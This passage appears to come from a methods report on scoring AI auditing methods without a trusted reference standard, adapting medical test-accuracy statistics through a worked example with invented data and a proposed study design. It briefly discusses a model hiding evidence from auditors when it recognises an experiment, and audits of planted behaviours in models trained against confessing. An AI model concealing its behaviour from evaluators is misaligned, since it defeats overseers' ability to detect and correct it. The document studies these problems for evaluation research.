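For some claims, especially about motives, investigators may be unable to agree on any reference. The FDA's 2007 guidance advises test developers to use a reference standard if one exists, at least on a subset of patients if using it on everyone is impractical. If none exists, they should consider constructing one, for instance by asking an expert panel to define criteria. If that is impossible, they should compare the new test with another method and report agreement, without using the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity".

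The arithmetic stays the same. *Positive percent agreement* is the share of the other method's positive results on which the new test is also positive, and *negative percent agreement* is the corresponding share for negative results. In the FDA's earlier example of 220 people, these are 90.9% and 97.2%. The names differ to show that nobody has established which results are correct. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) recommends the same change of wording when researchers have compared a medical AI only with a method that does not qualify as a reference standard.

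The FDA advises against using overall agreement as the only measure. In another of its examples, two tests each agree with the comparison method on 552 of 572 people, or 96.5%. But one test detects 40 of the 59 people who tested positive by the comparison method, and the other detects 40 of 41. Chance alone can also produce high agreement. If two auditing methods each accepted 80% of candidates at random, they would agree on 68% of them.

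Even when agreement is reported separately for positive and negative results, it changes with prevalence, as apparent sensitivity does. If the 220-person example had four times as many people without the condition, positive agreement would fall from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test had changed. Two studies of the same auditing method could therefore report very different agreement just because one included more false candidates.

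Measuring agreement between two methods also can't show which one is right when they differ, or whether both are wrong when they agree. In the 220-person example, both tests give the same wrong result for seven people.

Agreement figures are still useful if evaluators describe the comparison method and publish the full table of counts, as the FDA recommends. For a disputed case such as o3, an evaluator could report how often an auditing method agrees with each group of investigators. A developer could then see which group's judgement the method tends to match, and use the disagreements to choose the next experiments.

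## A worked example: scoring an auditing method against uncertain causes

The data in this example are invented. Suppose that an evaluator collects 200 natural behaviours of one AI model and lists five candidate causes for each, which gives 1,000 candidates. All of them are claims about features of the prompt. An auditing method reads the transcripts and accepts or rejects each candidate. Separately, investigators edit the prompt to remove the suspected feature and rerun the model. They accept the candidate if the behaviour's rate changes by at least 50 percentage points, and otherwise reject it. The verdicts divide as follows:

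| | Reference accepts | Reference rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing method accepts | 17.15% | 13.85% | 31.0% |
| Auditing method rejects | 7.35% | 61.65% | 69.0% |
| Total | 24.5% | 75.5% | 100% |

These are the shares from the earlier correction example, but the reference's error rates are no longer given. As in a real audit, the evaluator has to assume or measure them.

### Changing what is assumed about the reference

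Against the reference as it stands, the auditing method has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.82. Applying the correction for known error rates to the same shares, with independent errors, gives these results:

| Assumption about the reference | Corrected figure for the auditing method | 95% interval, 1,000 candidates | 95% interval, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity 1.00 | Sensitivity 0.70 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.52–0.88 |
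| Specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.80 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.58–1 |
| Specificity 0.90 | Sensitivity 0.97 | 0.86–1 | 0.63–1 |
| Sensitivity 0.70 | Specificity 0.90 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.79–1 |
| Sensitivity 0.90 | Specificity 0.84 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.74–0.93 |

The intervals come from a standard approximation that treats the candidates as independent and the assumed error rates as exact. Any interval that would extend above 1 ends at 1.

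If the method's errors are independent of the reference's, the method's corrected sensitivity doesn't depend on the reference's assumed sensitivity. Causes that the reference misses have no effect on it, as with the cases blood culture missed in the typhoid example, so only the reference's false acceptances matter. For the method's specificity, only the causes that the reference misses matter.

Changing the reference's assumed specificity by ten percentage points changes the method's estimated sensitivity by 27 points, much more than the sampling error with 1,000 candidates. The effect is so large because most candidates are false. With a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.70, the reference would wrongly accept about 76 candidates, almost a third of all it accepts.

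If errors are independent, the data require the reference's specificity to be at least 0.89 and its sensitivity at least 0.55, because lower values would imply that the method's accuracy is above 1. Without assuming independence, the data require only that the specificity exceed 0.755, because an informative reference with lower specificity would accept more than 24.5% of candidates even if none were real.

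### Fewer candidates, and several from one behaviour

With 100 candidates, the reference accepts only about 25. If its specificity is 0.95, the interval for the method's sensitivity runs from 0.58 to 1, so the method might miss anywhere from none to about two fifths of real causes. About 6% of such studies would produce a corrected sensitivity above 1 by chance. Small samples can produce even worse estimates. In one scenario that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated, the average corrected sensitivity in studies of 50 or 80 participants was about minus 20 trillion.

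The true intervals are probably wider still, because an auditing method that misunderstands a behaviour is likely to misjudge several of its candidate causes. Medical researchers have the same problem when they examine several teeth or arteries in one patient. Genders, Spronk and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data*, advise them to examine the correlation between such observations and allow for it.

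The formula for effective votes, used earlier for panels of judges, also applies to candidates. With five candidates per behaviour and a correlation of 0.3 between their contributions to the estimate, 1,000 candidates provide as much information as 455 unrelated ones, so the interval around 0.80 widens from 0.73–0.87 to 0.69–0.91. With 100 candidates from 20 behaviours, the interval runs from 0.47 to 1.

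The 0.3 is a guess, which an evaluator can avoid by resampling whole behaviours. This means drawing 200 behaviours at random with replacement, keeping all five candidates for each, recalculating the sensitivity, and repeating the process thousands of times. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists*, a study of incidental findings on dental X-rays, resampled patients in the same way. The interval for the first expert's sensitivity was 88.8% to 94.1%, almost the same as a simple calculation that ignores clustering gives, so clustering made little difference there.

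Accounting for how tasks are grouped can make a large difference elsewhere. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good AI systems on tasks from 40 software repositories, ten tasks from each. Treating the tasks as unrelated produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Analysing the tasks by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

Behaviours can be related too. For one of their datasets, Karvonen and colleagues cut 346 simulated conversations at different points to produce 2,061 prompts. An evaluator using such prompts should resample whole conversations.

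### Complications that are rare in medicine

A patient can have two diseases, but an AI behaviour may routinely have several causes in one prompt. If the reference has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the invented data contain 300 real causes, or 1.5 per behaviour. Scoring each candidate separately allows for multiple causes but does not keep the errors independent. Suppose that half of the real causes act alone, and that the reference detects 95% of these and the auditing method 90%. The other half have a backup cause, and the rates fall to 45% and 70%. The averages are still 0.70 and 0.80, but both tend to miss the same causes. The method's corrected sensitivity would be 0.84 instead of 0.80, even if it shared no technology with the reference.

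Concealment is harder to deal with, because a model might behave differently when it recognises an experiment, whereas a patient can't hide an infection from a blood test. Surveys on sensitive subjects are a closer comparison. *Detecting underreporters of abortions and miscarriages* compared two ways of asking the same women about abortions. It found that 422 women reported an abortion both times and 312 only once. Women who concealed an abortion both times look the same in the data as women who never had one.

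Suppose that another 50 of the candidates in the invented data are real, but the model hides the evidence from both the auditing method and the investigators. These would be among the candidates that both reject, so the table would not change, but the method's true sensitivity would be 240/350, or 0.69, instead of 0.80. Hidden evidence threatens claims about motives more than claims about visible behaviour, which the model is already showing.

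Finally, one company's models may fill several roles in the test. In the main experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, Claude models proposed the causes, counted how often each behaviour occurred, and acted as the auditor. Even though the labels come from measured rates, if these models misread the answers in the same way, the error could affect both the labels and the auditor's conclusions.

Using models from different companies only partly reduces this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that better judges will not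 necessarily make more independent mistakes.

### The advantage of being able to rerun a model

Investigators can copy a model and rerun it as often as their resources allow, which improves the reference's specificity. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, the measured rate will still change by at least 50 percentage points in about 4% of experiments with ten responses before the edit and ten after. If every false candidate had this error rate, the reference's specificity would be 0.96, and the method's corrected sensitivity would be 0.78 instead of 0.70. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the chance of such an error is about one in 7,000.

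*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used ten responses per prompt when it repeated the CHIVE procedure on another model, Qwen3.6-27B. That saves money and may be acceptable for training data, where a few wrong labels do less harm than in a reference standard.

Rerunning removes chance errors but not systematic ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes two AI judges that gave highly consistent verdicts when rerun (test–retest reliability above 0.95) but were clearly biased towards answers in a particular position. A confounded prompt edit will likewise give the same misleading result every time.

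Investigators can check for one kind of systematic error with placebo edits, which reword the prompt without removing the suspected feature. Karvonen and colleagues found that minor rewording changed some behaviours, such as naming a story's protagonist "Anna" instead of "Sarah". An investigator who removed a feature from such a prompt might wrongly conclude that the feature had determined the name.

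Suppose the evaluator tries one placebo edit on each of the 200 behaviours, and none changes the behaviour by 50 points. The true rate of such false alarms is very likely below 1.5%. If the reference had no other source of false acceptances, the method's corrected sensitivity would be between 0.70 and 0.73, rather than between 0.70 and 0.97. Placebo edits do not show how often a real edit accidentally changes something else, so investigators also need to vary how they remove each feature. Karvonen and colleagues had an agent make its own version of each edit, and about 90% of the claims held up.

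### Known-error correction

The correction requires error rates that apply to the candidates being scored, and errors in the method that are independent of errors in the reference. Simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues support it when both conditions hold. Audits will often fail the independence condition, because backup causes alone can lead the method and the reference to make the same errors.

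The first condition raises the question of where the error rates come from. Obradović acknowledges that measuring a reference's errors seems to require another reference, whose own errors must then be measured. He suggests using laboratory performance and accumulating evidence from other sources, such as autopsies. The nearest equivalent to laboratory performance in AI is a score on planted behaviours, which may not transfer to behaviours that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues found large differences even among planted behaviours. On models trained on documents and given the simpler training against confessing, tools that read or alter internal activity raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. When document-trained models had the stricter training, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points.

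The correction therefore carries over in part. It can show how much a result depends on the reference, as in the table of corrected figures, but a single corrected number would be misleading. It works better for grading error, where human regrading can supply the error rates.

### Bounds

Obradović's bounds also need the reference's error rates, or a plausible range for them, but they do not require independence. For the invented data, they give the following ranges for the method's sensitivity:

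| Assumption | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 0.70/0.95 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Reference 0.70/0.95, and the method tends to repeat its errors | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Reference sensitivity 0.70, specificity anywhere from 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Reference 0.90/0.99 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

In the second row, even the uncorrected figure of 0.70 is too high. Evaluators should take this possibility seriously if they suspect that the auditing agent and the investigators share blind spots.

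Bounds carry over fully from medical testing to AI audits, because their derivation doesn't depend on whether the cases are patients or candidate causes. Their drawback is that they rule out almost nothing when the reference is poorly understood, as the third row shows. The last row shows what a better reference would achieve.

### Composite rules

A composite needs components that test the same claim and fail for different reasons. If one positive result is enough to accept a cause, each component must also almost never give a positive result for a false cause. Sheshadri and colleagues provide some evidence that different audit tools miss different behaviours. With plain chat, their agent identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but its tendency to defer to users in only 17. With added summaries from the Petri auditing program, the agent identified the concern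 for animal welfare in 37 audits and the deference in 41. But the experiment tested the discovery of behaviours, and nobody has shown that methods for confirming causes complement each other in this way.

For claims about prompts, the simplest composite uses two differently designed edits that remove the same feature, and counts the feature as a cause only if both edits change the behaviour. If each edit accepts 5% of false causes and their errors are independent, the pair accepts 0.25%. The pair will miss more real causes than one edit does, and it won't reveal backup causes, because both edits leave the backup in place.

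Composite reference standards, which combine the results of several tests, carry over only partly to AI audits. Claims about training data rarely have more than one practical test, and claims about motives may have no test that everyone accepts.

### Hui–Walter across model families

An evaluator might apply the auditing method and the reference to two model families, such as Gemma and Qwen, and use Hui and Walter's method to estimate both accuracies without knowing either in advance. This requires real causes to be more common among the candidates from one family, which is plausible because Karvonen and colleagues found fewer behaviours with a concrete cause in more capable models. It also requires the auditing method and the reference each to be as accurate on one family as on the other. That is much less plausible, because training strongly affected the results of Sheshadri and colleagues.

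Suppose the invented data come from the first family. In the second family, the reference is equally accurate, but only 10% of candidates are real and the auditing method's sensitivity is 0.60 instead of 0.80. Hui and Walter's equations then give a single sensitivity of 0.87, which is higher than the true value in either family. The solution fits both tables perfectly, so the evaluator would see no sign of the error.

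Veterinary researchers often use this design and have recorded its weaknesses. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis*, a study of cattle in New Zealand, notes that other researchers have called such models "weakly identifiable", meaning their results can depend heavily on the assumptions. The study's assumption that its two tests err independently is reasonable because one detects antibodies and the other detects the bacterium's DNA, but two AI-based methods would rarely differ as much.

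The design can also need very large samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for vaccinated cattle, considers 80,000 samples. According to the paper, if the test's accuracy differs between vaccinated and unvaccinated animals, assuming it is the same will bias the results for the two groups in opposite directions.

*Hui and Walter's latent-class model extended to estimate diagnostic test properties* partly remedies this by letting each group's accuracy vary around a shared average. But two tests in two populations already use all six data points. The extra unknowns would require many more model families or strong priors, so the design does not currently carry over to audits.

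### Latent class models with three tests

Evaluators need only one population when they use three tests whose errors are independent. They will usually be tempted to use three AI judges, whose errors are related. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes this to shared training data, similar architectures and shared prompt templates. It also proves that adding judges may not help. In some cases, even when every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence keeps making a constant share of errors however many judges there are, while a method that correctly models the dependence makes almost none.

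If nothing is known about the dependence, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that a panel's verdicts are compatible with any prevalence from 0 to 1, because the judges may be agreeing about something unrelated to the truth. Assuming that real causes attract at least as many positive votes as false ones does not help, because the two could still attract equal numbers.

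Human checks solve this problem without assuming independence. Suppose a panel of AI judges unanimously accepts 15% of candidates, and checks on a random sample of these show that at least 90% are real. Then at least 13.5% of all candidates are real. If the panel unanimously rejects 60%, and at least 95% of those are false, the prevalence is at most 43%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also advise recording which judge gave which verdict. In their data on toxic comments, using this information instead of a vote count roughly halved the width of the range of possible prevalences.

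A better set of three tests would use different kinds of evidence. For claims about prompts, the third test could search ordinary conversations to see whether the behaviour is more common when the suspected feature is present. Other differences between users could bias the result, but the search would not share the flaws of an investigator's edits. Latent class models partly carry over to such combinations, preferably with a random sample of verified cases, but not to panels made up only of AI judges.

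Evaluators can also report how the estimate changes as they allow for more dependence. In one simulated example, Ameur and colleagues assumed independence and estimated a success rate of 0.502, when the true rate was 0.525. Allowing for half of the actual dependence gave a range of 0.457 to 0.547, and allowing for all of it gave 0.413 to 0.597. Evaluators have to base the amount they allow for on something other than the judges' verdicts.

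### Panels of investigators

A panel's verdict is a usable reference only if the members do not see the auditing method's report and they answer a precisely worded question. The dispute over o3 showed the need for precise wording. There seem to be no figures on how reproducible panel verdicts on AI behaviour are.

Panels therefore carry over in part. Most claims about prompts don't need one, because an experiment is cheaper and more reliable. Panels are most needed for claims about motives, but there is also the least evidence that they judge those claims correctly. A panel of AI models has all the problems of a set of AI judges, even if the models discuss the case first.

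| Tool | What would have to hold | Most relevant evidence | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-error correction | Error rates apply to these candidates, and errors are independent | Works in simulations with independent errors, but backup causes and differences between models undermine both conditions | In part |
| Bounds | Error rates, or a range for them, are known | The mathematics needs no independence, but the ranges can be very wide | Fully |
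| Composite rules | Components test the same claim and fail differently | Audit tools find different behaviours, but a loose rule accepts many false causes | In part |
| Hui–Walter across model families | Accuracy is the same in each family, and errors are independent | Success on planted behaviours varies sharply with training | Not at all at present |
| Three-test latent class models | Errors are independent, or the dependence is known | Errors are correlated even between AI models from different companies | In part with different kinds of evidence, not at all with AI judges alone |
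| Panels | Members are blinded, and the question is precise | The o3 dispute made progress, but reproducibility is unknown | In part |

### A study design

An evaluator could combine the useful parts of these methods in one study of claims about prompts.

1. **Define a real cause.** Before anyone sees the results, the evaluator sets one cut-off for all candidates, so that causes of moderate strength stay in the study. A candidate could count as real if removing its feature changes the behaviour's rate by at least 50 points, either alone or after the removal of other suspected features.
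2. **Collect the cases.** The evaluator finds 200 behaviours in randomly chosen conversations and lists five believable candidates for each. The share of real causes should be left as it is, without balancing true and false candidates.
3. **Keep the verdicts apart.** The auditing method judges all 1,000 candidates. The people and AI agents who carry out the experiments don't see its verdicts.
4. **Run the reference.** Investigators test every candidate with two differently designed edits, collecting 30 responses for each. They also test one placebo edit per behaviour.
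5. **Verify a random sample.** For 40 randomly chosen behaviours, investigators test all 32 combinations of the five features, and people check the edits and the counts. This produces 200 candidates with a much more reliable verdict, of which perhaps 60 are real.
6. **Combine the results.** The evaluator uses AIPW to estimate the share of candidates that are real, and the share that are both real and accepted by the auditing method. Dividing the second by the first gives the method's sensitivity, and the same calculation for false candidates gives its specificity. Neither figure requires independent errors.
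7. **Report the uncertainty.** The report includes the full table of verdicts and intervals based on resampling whole behaviours. It also gives the bounds for a plausible range of reference errors, since the verified cases may contain mistakes too.

The study would need about 110,000 responses from the model. Karvonen and colleagues collected more than 140,000 from each model just to look for behaviours. The investigations that followed cost about $3,300 per model in fees for the investigating AI, so a study of this size is affordable. Randomly choosing which behaviours to verify loses little precision. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the variance with random checks was only about 8% higher than with the best possible way of choosing cases to check.

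Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish three properties of a reference that researchers often confuse: independence, accuracy and construct validity. In this study, blinding makes the reference independent of the auditing method, and the verified sample measures the reference's accuracy. Construct validity is whether the reference measures what the evaluator claims to be studying. The reference here measures causes in the prompt. The evaluator could retrain the model to check a few claims about training data, but should report those results separately. For claims about motives, the evaluator should report only how often the auditing method agrees with a blinded panel.
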